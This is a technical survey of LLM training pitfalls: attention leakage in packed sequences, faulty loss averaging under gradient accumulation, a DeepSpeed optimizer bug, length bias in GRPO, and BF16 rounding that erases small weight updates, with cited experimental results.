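The strongest evidence that leakage is harmful comes from BERT. When Krell and colleagues packed its pretraining data without masks or position restarts, loss and accuracy became drastically worse, and longer training did not fix them. With the mask but without restarted positions, accuracy stopped at 71.8 percent, just short of the 72.1 percent target. These results probably overstate the danger for current language models, because BERT's attention runs in both directions and leakage therefore affects every example in a row, including the first. In the nine-token row, 40 of the 81 token pairs would cross the boundary.

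Researchers have also drawn different conclusions from the same evidence. Krell and colleagues cite an experiment with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, in which mixing documents in a row lowered scores by an average of 0.35 percent. They take this as a sign that leakage matters, but Ding and colleagues cite the RoBERTa work as showing very little degradation.

In an early example, *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models of 30 and 175 billion weights to follow instructions, using about 1,500 tasks and packed rows of 2,048 tokens. They report that a block-diagonal mask improved "both stability and performance", but give no figures.

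Ding and colleagues give figures, but for pretraining. They trained models with 13 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. Two differed only in whether a mask stopped documents in the same sequence from attending to each other. A third used the mask and also avoided cutting documents unnecessarily. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. The other rows show average scores, where higher is better.

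| Ding and colleagues (pretraining) | No mask | Mask | Mask and fewer cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9.64 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
| Reading comprehension | 46.71 | 47.92 | 48.92 |
| Inference between sentences | 49.26 | 50.35 | 52.31 |
| Following the context | 40.60 | 42.41 | 46.30 |
| Summarization | 12.16 | 11.79 | 13.14 |
| Common sense | 64.38 | 64.77 | 64.84 |

The mask improved perplexity and scores on four of the five groups of tasks, but the summarization score fell by 0.37 points. With only one model per setting, that fall could be chance. The unmasked model may also have had more practice at reading several texts in a row, which could help with the five worked examples in each summarization prompt. However, most of the reading comprehension prompts also contained worked examples, and the mask raised those scores. The table shows that a lower loss doesn't guarantee a better score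 on every task.

The most direct evidence from fine-tuning comes from Dong and colleagues, who fine-tuned three models of seven or eight billion weights using random packing, with and without a mask. They tested the models on helpfulness, programming and grade-school math, for nine comparisons in total. The mask improved the score in six and made no difference in three. The gains were small, averaging 0.4 points. The largest was 1.1 points, in how often a judging model preferred the fine-tuned model's answers over GPT-3.5's. On the programming test, the only difference between the masked and unmasked versions was one problem out of 164.

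Dong and colleagues report averages and standard deviations over five runs, with deviations of at most 0.6 points. These deviations probably don't measure the spread across seeds. All 21 programming averages in their comparison correspond to a whole number of solved problems out of 164, which would be unlikely if each were the average of five different results. If the true spread across seeds is several points, as in some other fine-tuning experiments, differences of this size are weak evidence about leakage.

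Larger differences appeared when they tested for bias. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on two classification tasks. In Jigsaw, the model judges whether online comments are toxic, and they tested whether it treats comments differently depending on race. In Adult, the model predicts from a person's details whether their income exceeds $50,000, and they tested whether it treats men and women differently. The table shows accuracy with zero, four or 32 solved examples in the prompt.

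| Dong and colleagues (fine-tuning) | Padding | Packing, no mask | Packing, mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, no examples | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Jigsaw, 4 examples | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Jigsaw, 32 examples | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Adult, no examples | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Adult, 4 examples | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Adult, 32 examples | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Leakage lowered scores by six points on Jigsaw with no examples in the prompt and by 15 points on Adult with four, far more than on any of the general benchmarks. But on Jigsaw with examples in the prompt, the unmasked model did slightly better.

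The fairness scores can be misleading without accuracy alongside them. One of them, the demographic parity difference, is the gap between two groups in how often the model gives them the positive label. On Jigsaw, it was 0.10 without the mask and 0.08 with it, regardless of the number of examples. On Adult with four examples, the unmasked model had a gap of exactly zero, but its accuracy was 0.50, which suggests that it gave everyone the same answer. Dong and colleagues observed this behavior in their baselines when the prompt contained many examples. A developer who checked only the fairness score on Adult would have concluded that leakage improved the model.

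### Can neighboring examples help?

Dong and colleagues' models did best on math and programming when the examples in a sequence were related but not nearly identical, with no mask between them. With this packing, Llama 3 8B scored 66.7 on grade-school math and 42.7 on programming, compared with 62.5 and 37.8 for random packing with a mask. The other two models gained between 3 and 7.5 points on these tests.

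Part of the math gain may come from practice with the test format. The test prompt had four solved problems before the question, so it resembled a packed row of related problems. This can't be the whole explanation, because the programming prompts contained no solved examples.

Packing similar examples together isn't enough on its own either. When Dong and colleagues packed each example with its nearest neighbors, the judge preferred Mistral 7B's answers 55.3 percent of the time, down from 62.4 percent with unmasked random packing. That method also reused popular examples, one of them in 94 packs, so repetition could explain the drop.

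The case for related context lacks an important control, a run with the same related packs and the mask switched on. Packing related examples together also puts them in the same update, which could change the result even if no token attended across a boundary. Only the masked run would show how much of the gain comes from attention across examples.

Unrelated neighboring examples may teach a model the opposite, that earlier text is irrelevant. Wang and colleagues don't describe a mask between their packed examples, and in the 2024 version of their paper they argue that the marker at the end of each example is enough for the model to distinguish them. Krell and colleagues had rejected this idea for BERT, arguing that a separator doesn't prevent leakage.

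Wang and colleagues saw a possible consequence when they fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 200,000 conversations, each with a single question and answer. With packing, the model's score on competition math fell significantly when the prompt contained four solved problems. Their explanation is that a packed row of unrelated exchanges looks like one long conversation in which the earlier turns never matter, so the model learns to neglect the solved problems too. Adding a small share of real multi-turn conversations (2.5% to 5%) restored the score.

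The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Wang and colleagues found no such drop with another set of 200,000 single-turn conversations, which they had collected themselves, and they suspect that data quality made the difference. Dong and colleagues' unmasked random packing also did almost no harm on grade-school math, where the prompt again contained four solved problems. Their Adult result fits the explanation much better, because the unmasked model did nearly as well as the others when the prompt had no examples but fell to chance level when it had four. If neglect of context is the cause, a mask should prevent it, because the model could no longer attend to the unrelated exchanges, but Wang and colleagues did not report that test.

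### Refusals with and without leakage

None of these studies measured whether leakage changes how often a model refuses harmful requests. The bias tests come closest to measuring safety, but they cover only two classification tasks and one model.

Packing examples without a mask could plausibly make a model less safe in some ways and safer in others. Suppose a row contains a harmful request and its refusal, followed by a cooking question and a helpful answer. Without a mask, the model is trained to give the helpful answer while the harmful request is still in its context. This could make it less sensitive to warning signs from earlier in a conversation. But learning to disregard earlier exchanges might also protect it against jailbreaks that fill the prompt with invented conversations in which the assistant complies with harmful requests.

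Packing similar instructions together could also put several refusals in the same row, where the model could predict the later ones partly by copying the earlier ones. It would then get less practice at recognizing a harmful request with no earlier refusals to copy, as it must when a user's first message is harmful.

A clean experiment would keep the rows, their order and the number of updates fixed, turn only the mask on or off, and repeat the training with several seeds. Dong and colleagues' comparison of random packing with and without a mask comes close to this design. Their training data covered general instructions, programming and math, so testing refusals would also require training examples in which the assistant refuses.

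## Gradient accumulation: is the loss averaged over the right number of tokens?

Gradient accumulation can change what a model learns if the loss is divided by the wrong number of tokens, even though the method only splits a sum into parts and adds them up again. The loss is usually an average over trained tokens, so a program that processes one micro-batch at a time needs the token count from all the micro-batches to divide correctly. Widely used fine-tuning software used the wrong divisor for years.

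### Three averages

In a global batch with B examples and N trained tokens, a token mean gives every token a weight of 1/N, while an example mean gives each token in an example of n tokens a weight of 1/(B·n). Now split the batch into G micro-batches, where micro-batch k has N_k trained tokens and a summed loss of S_k. The standard loss function averages over whatever tokens it receives, so it returns S_k/N_k. If the program divides each of these results by G and adds them up, it gets

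mean of means = (1/G) Σ_k S_k/N_k

The token mean is Σ_k S_k divided by Σ_k N_k, where S_k is the summed loss and N_k is the number of trained tokens in micro-batch k. Averaging the means of the G micro-batches gives the same result if every micro-batch has the same number of trained tokens. Otherwise, a token in micro-batch k has a weight of 1/(G·N_k) instead of 1/N, where N is the total number of trained tokens. That weight is too large if the micro-batch has fewer trained tokens than average, and too small if it has more.

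For example, one micro-batch might contain only a 10-token refusal and another only a 990-token answer. The token mean gives every token a weight of 1/1,000, so the refusal gets 1 percent of the total weight. The mean of means gives each refusal token a weight of 1/20 and each answer token a weight of 1/1,980. The refusal then gets 50 percent of the total, and each of its tokens counts 50 times as much as it does under the token mean.

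When a micro-batch holds more than one example, the mean of the micro-batch means no longer matches the example mean either, and each example's weight depends on which others share its micro-batch. Suppose the global batch has two 10-token refusals and two 990-token answers.

| How the program splits the batch | Weight of the two refusals together |
|---|---|
| All four examples in one micro-batch | 1% |
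| Each refusal with an answer | 1% |
| The refusals together, the answers together | 50% |
| Every example alone | 50% |

A developer who shuffles the data and uses micro-batches of two would get the second row about two-thirds of the time and the third row otherwise. The same refusal could therefore have a weight of 0.5 percent in one pass through the data and 25 percent in the next. A developer who processed all four examples at once on a larger GPU would always get 1 percent.

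The same fault arises when several GPUs split a batch. Each GPU computes the average loss over its own tokens, and the software then averages the gradients across GPUs. To correct this, the GPUs add up their token counts. Each one then divides its summed loss by the total count and multiplies by the number of GPUs, because averaging the gradients will divide by that number. With 10 trained tokens on one GPU and 990 on another, each divides its summed loss by 1,000 and doubles the result, and the average of the two results is the mean loss over all 1,000 tokens.

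Limozin and colleagues trace the error to software written for pretraining. In pretraining, packing fills every row with text and the program trains on all of it, so every micro-batch has the same number of trained tokens and the shortcut is harmless. Fine-tuning usually leaves prompts out of the loss. Two full rows of 2,048 tokens might then contain 1,800 and 300 trained tokens, and a token in the second row would count six times as much as one in the first. Packing reduces the differences in trained tokens between micro-batches but doesn't remove them.

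### How developers found the error, and where it survived

According to Unsloth, a developer named Zhaofeng discovered in 2021 that gradient accumulation raised the training loss, and Benjamin Marie rediscovered this in October 2024.

Unsloth reproduced the effect with a global batch of 16 examples, split into micro-batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. Training loss rose with the number of micro-batches. When its developers removed the denominator and simply summed the token losses, the curves for all five splits coincided. Summing also involves rounding, so rounding could not have been the main cause.

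They also measured the distance between the weights of a LoRA adapter trained on full batches and those of adapters trained with accumulation. The distance grew from 0.020 to 0.029 as the number of micro-batches rose, and they estimated that rounding accounted for about 0.007 of it. The error therefore reached the weights, but the distance between weights doesn't measure how differently two models behave.

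The faulty loss can also be lower than the correct one. Unsloth's proof that it is always higher assumes that every example has the same total loss regardless of its length, which makes each token of a short example harder to predict. If the refusal tokens in the example above had a loss of 0.2 each and the answer tokens a loss of 1.0, the correct token mean would be 0.99 and the faulty mean of means 0.6. A developer who looked only for a suspiciously high loss would miss this error.

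On 17 October 2024, two days after publishing its analysis, Unsloth announced that it had worked with Hugging Face to fix the problem in Hugging Face's trainers. According to Hugging Face, its main trainer now counts the prediction targets in all the micro-batches of an update and passes this number to the loss function. A custom loss function must accept this number and divide by it. If it doesn't, the trainer divides by the number of micro-batches instead, so a custom loss that averages over the tokens in each micro-batch brings back the mean of means.

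Related errors kept appearing. In a forum thread titled *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?*, a user of version 4.46.1 of Hugging Face's library reported a much larger loss with accumulation than without. Another error involved label smoothing, which trains the model to give the correct token slightly less than full probability. The smoothing code averaged the loss only within each micro-batch, but the trainer treated it as already averaged over the whole batch and didn't divide by the number of micro-batches. Splitting a batch into eight micro-batches therefore made the gradient roughly eight times as large. Adam largely cancels a constant factor like this, but many developers also cap the size of the gradient, and the cap would then apply far more often.

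Other software took longer to correct. The developers of verl, a popular program for reinforcement learning, fixed their version of the averaging error in November 2025. When Limozin and colleagues published their results in April 2026, two other training programs, OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory, still had the error, and the team submitted a correction to OpenRLHF. Some vendors now address the issue in their documentation, including Cerebras, whose *Training with number of tokens loss scaling* tells users to compute the token count over the entire batch, whether they accumulate gradients or spread the work over several machines.

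Scaling errors can also affect only one part of a loss. *ATTUNE* (2026), a paper on tuning large training runs for speed, lists a setting that splits a model into 32 consecutive stages on different GPUs. This setting halved the load-balancing loss, an extra term that spreads work evenly among a model's specialized subnetworks, but did not change the main loss. With another setting, the first loss value matched the baseline exactly, and the runs diverged only after the first update. Comparing the loss at the start of training would have missed that error, because the loss can be right while the gradient or the update is wrong.

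### Gradients that never reached the optimizer

The more damaging of the two bugs that Limozin and colleagues found was in gradient accumulation in DeepSpeed, a library for training models too large for the developer's GPUs. One feature keeps Adam's running averages in the computer's main memory and updates the weights there. The GPU adds up the gradients of the micro-batches, and DeepSpeed copies the total to main memory before each update.

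A change to DeepSpeed in September 2024 put the copying instruction in a code branch that ran only for the first micro-batch. The GPU still added up the later gradients correctly, but they never reached the optimizer. With eight micro-batches per update, the model would have learned from one eighth of the examples, while the program computed and logged the loss on all of them. The bug affected any software that combined this feature with accumulation, including Hugging Face's post-training library.

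Limozin and colleagues measured the damage by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 math problems with worked solutions. They trained it with OpenRLHF, which used DeepSpeed and also had the averaging error. The team fixed the two bugs separately and together. The table shows average scores on five math benchmarks and one general-knowledge benchmark, with standard deviations over three seeds.

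| Training setup | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| verl, written independently | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

Fixing the optimizer alone added 5.1 points, far more than the spread across seeds. Fixing the averaging error added 0.8 points when the optimizer bug was still present and 0.6 points when it wasn't. With three seeds per setup, the standard errors of these two differences are about 0.7 and 0.3 points, so the evidence that the averaging error lowered scores is fairly weak. The error had a clearer effect on the training curve, where the loss fluctuated much more from update to update until the team fixed the averaging.

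This experiment was also a mild test of the averaging error, because the solutions were all long, at about 4,200 tokens on average, and all taught the same kind of task. A token in a short solution might have received a few times too much weight, but the lengths never differed as much as those of a 10-token refusal and a 990-token answer. The small effect on math scores is therefore weak evidence of how much the error matters when training on mixed data.

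The optimizer bug also made the gradients look much smaller than in verl. That probably did less harm than the missing examples, since Adam largely cancels out the scale of the gradients.

### Which published conclusions fell

The two bugs also distorted comparisons between training methods, because researchers had used the damaged models as baselines. Several groups had proposed mixed-policy methods, which train a model on expert solutions and its own attempts at the same time, and reported that they beat the standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The groups had built the new methods in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, but some had trained their supervised baselines with the faulty software. In those comparisons, the bugs weakened the baselines but not the new methods.

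With the bugs fixed, supervised fine-tuning alone averaged 52.2 on six math benchmarks. That beat two mixed-policy methods, LUFFY and ReLIFT, which scored 46.3 and 48.8 when Limozin and colleagues reproduced them, as well as LUFFY's originally reported 50.1. Adding reinforcement learning, which completes the standard sequence, raised the average to 57.0, compared with 53.2 for the best published mixed-policy result. On Llama 3.1 8B, which was pretrained on less math, the standard sequence scored 43.7 and the best mixed-policy method 21.5.

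Correct fine-tuning also overturned a smaller conclusion, that Llama couldn't follow the full prompt. Earlier papers had used a simplified prompt for this reason, but the correctly fine-tuned model followed the full one without difficulty.

The bugs don't explain every weak baseline. The baseline for SRFT, the method that scored 53.2, used a learning rate ten times lower and a batch twice as large. When Limozin and colleagues copied those settings in bug-free software, the average on the benchmarks in the table above fell from 53.8 to 48.3. This ordinary choice of settings lowered the average about as much as both bugs together. SRFT also kept its lead on science and general-knowledge questions, with 62.5 against 59.9 for the bug-free baseline.

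Some of the evidence is indirect. ReLIFT's developers used LLaMA-Factory but did not release their exact configuration, and HPT's developers did not describe their fine-tuning in detail, so Limozin and colleagues had to assume that both methods inherited the problem. They also ran each reproduction of a mixed-policy method only once. Their results refute the published comparisons but not the idea behind the methods, because mixed-policy training might still help a model that has first gone through correct fine-tuning, which they point out nobody had tested.

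### Is equal weight per example a mistake?

The faulty average may often have been reasonable, since with one example per micro-batch it equals the example mean that NVIDIA's developers chose for the second stage of fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super. To see why they chose it, suppose one example has a 100,000-token document and a 50-token answer, and another has a short question and 20,000 tokens of reasoning. The loss covers only what the model should write, so the first example gets 0.25 percent of the weight under a token mean and half under an example mean.

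Two details of the recipe make the change in how the loss was averaged a more plausible cause of the model's recovery on tasks with long inputs and short outputs, though other causes are possible. Both stages used a learning rate of 0.00001, and each update covered about the same number of token positions (64 rows of 256,000 tokens in the first stage and 32 rows of 512,000 in the second).

NVIDIA's formula for Nemotron gives the same loss weights however the program splits the batch, so it isn't a reason to use the mean of means. Fireworks AI's fine-tuning service also keeps the choice of average separate from the splitting. The user chooses whether to divide by the number of tokens or sequences, and the program counts them over all the micro-batches before it updates the model.

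The Tulu 3 team's models had fallen behind others largely because of the averaging error, so the team summed the token losses instead of averaging them. It chose this loss after fine-tuning Llama 3 on an older dataset with several losses, learning rates and training lengths. A sum with a learning rate of 0.000005 worked best. Changing the loss meant readjusting the learning rate, so comparing a mean with a sum at the same learning rate isn't fair.

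Shestov, Levichev and colleagues (2024), in *Finetuning Large Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, found a much larger advantage for the sum. They trained a code model with 13 billion weights to recognize insecure Java functions, packing as many functions as would fit into each row and updating the weights after each row. A row held about 120 functions on average, but the number varied. The probability that the model ranked an insecure function above a secure one was 0.72 when the loss was summed over the functions in a row and 0.57 when it was averaged. Guessing would give 0.5.

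They attribute the difference to fairness, since a mean gives a function in a crowded row less influence than one in a sparse row. That effect seems too small to bring a model close to guessing. A sum over 120 functions is also about 120 times as large as a mean. Adam cancels most of this difference in scale, but it may still have interacted with other settings. They trained on only 810 examples and report a single score for each loss.

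Summing the loss and correctly averaging it over tokens differ only in how a token's weight varies from one update to the next. Song, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Rethinking Length-Based Training*, though they trained a small speech model from scratch rather than fine-tuning one. Over eight seeds, they compared the ordinary batch average with a loss divided by the same constant in every update.

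With 64 randomly chosen examples per batch, the token counts varied by about 4 percent, and changing the loss moved perplexity by only 0.001 from 31.857. Song and colleagues then put examples of similar length in the same batch during the first pass through the data, which nearly eliminates padding and so saves computing time. The token counts now varied by 31 percent. Under the batch average, grouping seemed to improve the model, lowering perplexity by 0.175, or about 0.5 percent. The improvement disappeared with the constant denominator, so the apparent benefit of grouping depended on how the loss was averaged over tokens.

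### Would the correct average weaken refusals?

Refusals are often much shorter than helpful answers, so the old error probably gave them extra weight. Suppose 5 percent of the training examples are refusals of 30 tokens and the rest are answers averaging 600 tokens. With one example per micro-batch, the faulty average gives the refusals 5 percent of the weight. A token mean gives them 0.26 percent, about one nineteenth as much. A developer who tuned the share of safety data under the faulty average and then updated the software would have reduced that data's influence, even with the same dataset.

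Correcting the average should therefore make a model refuse harmful requests less reliably if the refusals are short and the developer doesn't compensate. None of the studies discussed here tested this prediction. The closest evidence is from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, where short outputs got worse under a token mean, but those were answers to questions about long documents. Limozin and colleagues tested only math and general knowledge.

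The effect may also be small. A refusal mostly depends on its first few tokens, and once the model gives them a high probability, their gradient is close to zero whatever their weight. Less weight may therefore only make the model learn to refuse a little later in the run. The change should matter more if training is short, refusals are rare, or harmful and harmless requests look alike, so that examples of refusing and of helping pull the model in opposite directions.

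In the last of these cases, extra weight on refusals could also have made models refuse harmless requests, and correcting the average would then be an improvement. A test would have to measure both how often models refuse harmless requests and how often they comply with harmful ones. It could use the same examples in the same order, with the same number of updates, and change only the loss denominator. It would also need several seeds per setting.

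### The length bias in reinforcement learning

Developers face the same choice of average in reinforcement learning, where it is more complicated because answers can have negative scores. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several answers to a question, and each answer's score depends on how it compares with the others. The update then raises the probability of every token in an answer if its score is positive and lowers it if the score is negative.

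An example mean seems natural here because, as Lambert notes, developers care about whole answers rather than single tokens, but it introduces a length bias. Suppose the model writes two wrong answers with the same negative score, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. Each token of the longer answer gets only a tenth of the push that a token of the shorter one gets. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less per token, and wrong answers can grow longer over time. For correct answers, the bias favors short ones, because each of their tokens gets a stronger push. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, credits the work on a variant called Dr. GRPO with finding and removing this bias.

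Lambert compares three ways to normalize the loss, using answers of 5 and 10 tokens with total losses of 14 and 19. An example mean gives (2.8 + 1.9)/2 = 2.35, and a token mean gives 33/15 = 2.2. The third, used in Dr. GRPO, divides every answer's total loss by the same fixed length. With a length of 10, the two answers contribute 1.4 and 1.9. Each token has the same weight in every update, as it does with the summed loss that the Tulu 3 team chose for supervised fine-tuning.

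Experiments don't show that one average is always better. In *ARLArena*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained four-billion-parameter models on three interactive tasks and on math. Replacing the token mean with an example mean lowered the overall average score from 46.2 to 39.2. The score on one set of competition math problems fell from 50.0 to 27.6. They link this drop to the large differences in length among math answers. In a text-based household game, however, the success rate rose from 62.4 to 72.6 percent.

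*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) suggests that the better choice depends on the starting model. In its tests with Qwen3-8B, a token mean worked better for the raw pretrained model, while an example mean worked better on most datasets for the instruction-tuned version. The *ARLArena* results only partly fit this pattern. The math runs started from a raw model and did better with a token mean, but the three interactive tasks started from fine-tuned models and an example mean helped in only one.

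When a model trains on its own answers, even a correctly computed token mean depends on the global batch size. Suppose the model writes answers of 10 or 90 tokens, equally often. If each update uses one answer, each token has a weight of 1/10 in a short answer and 1/90 in a long one. If each update uses a thousand answers, the total length hardly varies, so all tokens have nearly the same weight. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) derives the general result that dividing by a random token count changes the expected training target, but says this doesn't establish that the averaging caused the gains it observed.

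### Training without accumulation

Developers could also avoid the problem by not accumulating gradients. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) argues that most developers should do this. Accumulation imitates a large batch, and in the paper's experiments small batches worked as well or better, down to a single example per update. Training without accumulation also uses less memory, because the program doesn't have to store a running total of the gradients.

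They explain the bad reputation of small batches by a setting that people forget to change. Adam's running average of squared gradients forgets old values at a rate β₂ per update. With β₂ = 0.95, the influence of a gradient halves after about 13 updates, which is some 216 examples at 16 examples per update but only 13 at one. The average then becomes too noisy to be useful. Marek and colleagues keep the half-life constant in tokens instead. When the batch size changes from B to B*, they set

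β₂* = β₂^(B*/B)

Reducing the batch size from 16 examples to one changes 0.95 to 0.997. The learning rate needs less adjustment than suggested by a common rule, which scales it with the square root of the batch size. Between batch sizes of 1 and 1,024, the best learning rate rose by a factor of about 3, whereas the rule predicts a factor of 32.

Most of their evidence comes from pretraining models with 30 million to 1.3 billion weights. They also fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on math problems and found that Adam could use one example per update instead of 16. They tried eight learning rates for each method, which many developers wouldn't do. They still recommend accumulation for training copies of a model on several devices with slow communication between them. On a single GPU, they advise using the smallest batch that keeps the processor busy, which may be a few thousand tokens.

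Moving to small batches changes the training recipe because the optimizer makes many more updates, just as it makes fewer under packing. It therefore isn't an efficiency optimization that leaves the model the same. Developers also still have to choose how to average the loss. With one example per update, the token mean divides each example's loss by that example's length, so the 10-token refusal and the 990-token answer count equally over the course of training, as they would under an example mean. To give every token the same weight, the developer would have to divide by a constant.

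## Mixed precision: which weight updates are lost to rounding?

Even when a training program divides the loss by the right number and computes the gradient accurately, rounding can leave much of the model unchanged. If an update is small compared with the weight it should change, the result can round back to the weight's old value. How often this happens depends on the number format, the learning rate and whether the program keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights.

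### Range and spacing

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent e and a fraction f, and its value is

±(1 + f) × 2ᵉ

The exponent bits determine how large or small a number can be, and the fraction bits determine how close together the numbers are. With p fraction bits, neighboring numbers between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹ are 2ᵉ⁻ᵖ apart, so the spacing doubles at every power of two.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Spacing near 0.02 |
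|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3 × 10³⁸ | 0.000000002 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.000015 |
| BF16 (bfloat16) | 8 | 7 | about 3 × 10³⁸ | 0.00012 |

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits. FP16 numbers are spaced eight times more closely, but FP16 rounds values much smaller than 0.00000006 to zero, and some gradients are that small. BF16 keeps those gradients but rounds weights more coarsely.

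### An update that disappears

The BF16 number closest to 0.02 is 0.0200195, and the next one up is 0.0201416. Suppose a weight equals 0.0200195 and Adam computes an increase of 0.00001, which is about the largest step it usually takes at a learning rate of 0.00001. The exact sum, 0.0200295, is below the midpoint between the two BF16 numbers, 0.0200806, so it rounds back to 0.0200195. The next update starts from the same value, so even a thousand such updates in a row would leave the weight unchanged.

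Smaller weights do change, because BF16 values are closer together near zero. BF16 loses every update smaller than 1/512 of the weight, and some updates of up to 1/256 (Singh 2026, *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*). An update of 0.00001, for example, can't change any weight above about 0.004. In one of the models Singh studied, a robot controller, 88 percent of the fine-tuned weights are above that size.

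This reverses the usual effect of a low learning rate, which is to let training settle closer to the best weights. Zamirai, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting BFloat16 Training*, studied plain gradient descent on a smooth loss, with weights w and best weights w*. They proved that rounding cancels the entire update once

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ε/(αL + ε) · minⱼ|w*ⱼ|

Here α is the learning rate, L limits how fast the gradient can change, and ε is 1/256 for BF16. If αL is 0.1, training stalls when the distance from the best weights is about 4 percent of the smallest of those weights. If αL is 0.001, it stalls when the distance is still 80 percent. Fine-tuning uses low learning rates, so it is more prone to this problem than pretraining.

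### Three ways to keep small updates

The standard remedy is to apply the updates to master weights, an FP32 copy of the weights. In the example above, the updates add up in this copy, but the BF16 weight doesn't change for the first six. On the seventh, the total passes the midpoint between two adjacent BF16 values, and the BF16 weight rounds to the next value.

Stochastic rounding preserves small updates on average without a higher-precision copy of the weights, but it adds noise. It randomly rounds up or down to one of the two nearest representable values, with a probability that depends on where the exact value lies between them. If those values are 0.000122 apart, an increase of 0.00001 covers 8.2 percent of the gap, so the weight moves up by the full gap 8.2 percent of the time and otherwise stays where it is. The average movement is exactly 0.00001. After 100 such updates, the weight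 has moved by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003.

Compensated summation, also called Kahan summation, stores what rounding removed in a second 16-bit number c and adds it to the next update u:

y = u + c

w′ = round(w + y)

c′ = y − (w′ − w)

In the example, c grows to 0.00006 over six updates. On the seventh, the weight jumps by 0.000122 and c becomes −0.000052, because the weight has moved that much too far. Storing c takes half as much memory as storing an FP32 copy of the weight.

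Zamirai and colleagues tested these methods on seven applications. Ordinary rounding lowered a BERT model's validation accuracy on a language task by seven points. Keeping only the weights in 32 bits removed the drop, which shows that the damage came from the weight update rather than the 16-bit arithmetic elsewhere. Stochastic rounding matched 32-bit training in five of the seven applications, and compensated summation matched it in the other two. *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training* (2025) cites later work in which a 420-million-weight language model had a 2 percent higher validation loss with stochastic rounding than with mixed precision. The paper reports that its own version of stochastic rounding, adapted to AdamW, outperformed mixed precision.

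### The original case for mixed precision

Micikevicius, Narang and colleagues at Baidu and NVIDIA first made the case for mixed precision in 2017. They stored weights, activations and gradients in FP16, with three safeguards. They kept a master copy of the weights in FP32 and summed the products in matrix multiplications in FP32. To keep small gradients from rounding to zero in FP16, they multiplied the loss by a constant before the backward pass, then divided the gradients by the same constant afterwards.

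Six image classifiers trained in mixed precision with unchanged settings finished within 0.3 points of their FP32 accuracy. An object detector failed to train without loss scaling but reached 77.1 percent with it, compared with 76.9 percent in FP32. A Mandarin speech recognizer got 15.0 percent of characters wrong in mixed precision and 15.8 percent in FP32. When Micikevicius and colleagues updated the FP16 weights directly, the recognizer's accuracy was 80 percent worse in relative terms.

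These results support equivalence only when the safeguards are used, and they come from models trained from scratch and judged by loss and accuracy. BF16 usually makes loss scaling unnecessary because it has a wider range than FP16, but it makes master weights more important because it is less precise. An FP16 weight starts to lose updates when it is about 2,048 times as large as the update, and a BF16 weight when it is only 256 times as large.

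### Fine-tuning without master weights

Some current software omits the master weights. Singh examined 12 open codebases for fine-tuning vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. In nine of them, a default or documented recipe stored trainable weights in BF16 with no FP32 copy. Four of these recipes trained full weight matrices, and the other five trained small LoRA adapters at learning rates high enough for full-sized updates to survive rounding. The guides for Hugging Face's LeRobot library call such a setting mixed precision. For one model, LeRobot accepts a request for FP32 weights but ignores it, so developers can confirm the format only by checking the weights in the running program.

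To measure the damage, Singh fine-tuned two robot models, SmolVLA and π₀.₅, both with LeRobot's recipe and with all trainable weights in FP32. For each model, the two setups used the same arithmetic, data, learning rate and number of updates. The table shows how often the robot completed its task, averaged over three seeds for SmolVLA and two for π₀.₅, with the final training loss in parentheses.

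| Model and learning rate | Mostly BF16 weights | FP32 weights |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, 0.0001 (default) | 59.3% (about 0.3) | 69.5% (0.26) |
| SmolVLA, 0.00001 | 4.3% (0.45) | 49.3% (0.32) |
| π₀.₅, 0.000025 (default) | 89.0% (0.19) | 97.7% (0.14) |
| π₀.₅, 0.0000025 | 5.1% (0.25) | 80.9% (0.19) |

Every run with FP32 weights beat every run without them. Training loss barely reflected the size of this advantage. For π₀.₅, the loss gap was 0.05 at the default learning rate and 0.06 at the lower rate, but the performance gap grew from 9 points to 76. The advantage also depended on how the model was tested. When SmolVLA replanned its movements every 10 actions instead of every 50, the performance gap at the default rate shrank from 10.2 to 4.2 points.

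Part of the gap may come from the choice of learning rate. Losing small updates has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate, so a higher rate might restore some of the performance, but Singh did not test this. At the lower rates, even the FP32 models had not finished learning. Singh also cites an experiment with a small language model on grade-school math, in which FP32 weights gave a higher held-out loss than BF16 weights at a learning rate of 0.0002 but a lower one at 0.0001 and 0.00005. Other work that Singh cites found pure BF16 good enough for continued pretraining in new languages.

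The loss can fall while most weights stay the same because a model has far more weights than it needs to fit a small dataset. Weights near zero still change, and so do larger ones when Adam takes a big enough step. In Singh's SmolVLA runs with every trainable weight in BF16 at the default learning rate, rounding erased 79 to 99 percent of the updates the program checked, but the surviving updates changed different weights at different times. Among SmolVLA models fine-tuned and published by other people, the median model had kept the original values of only 22 percent of the weights Singh examined.

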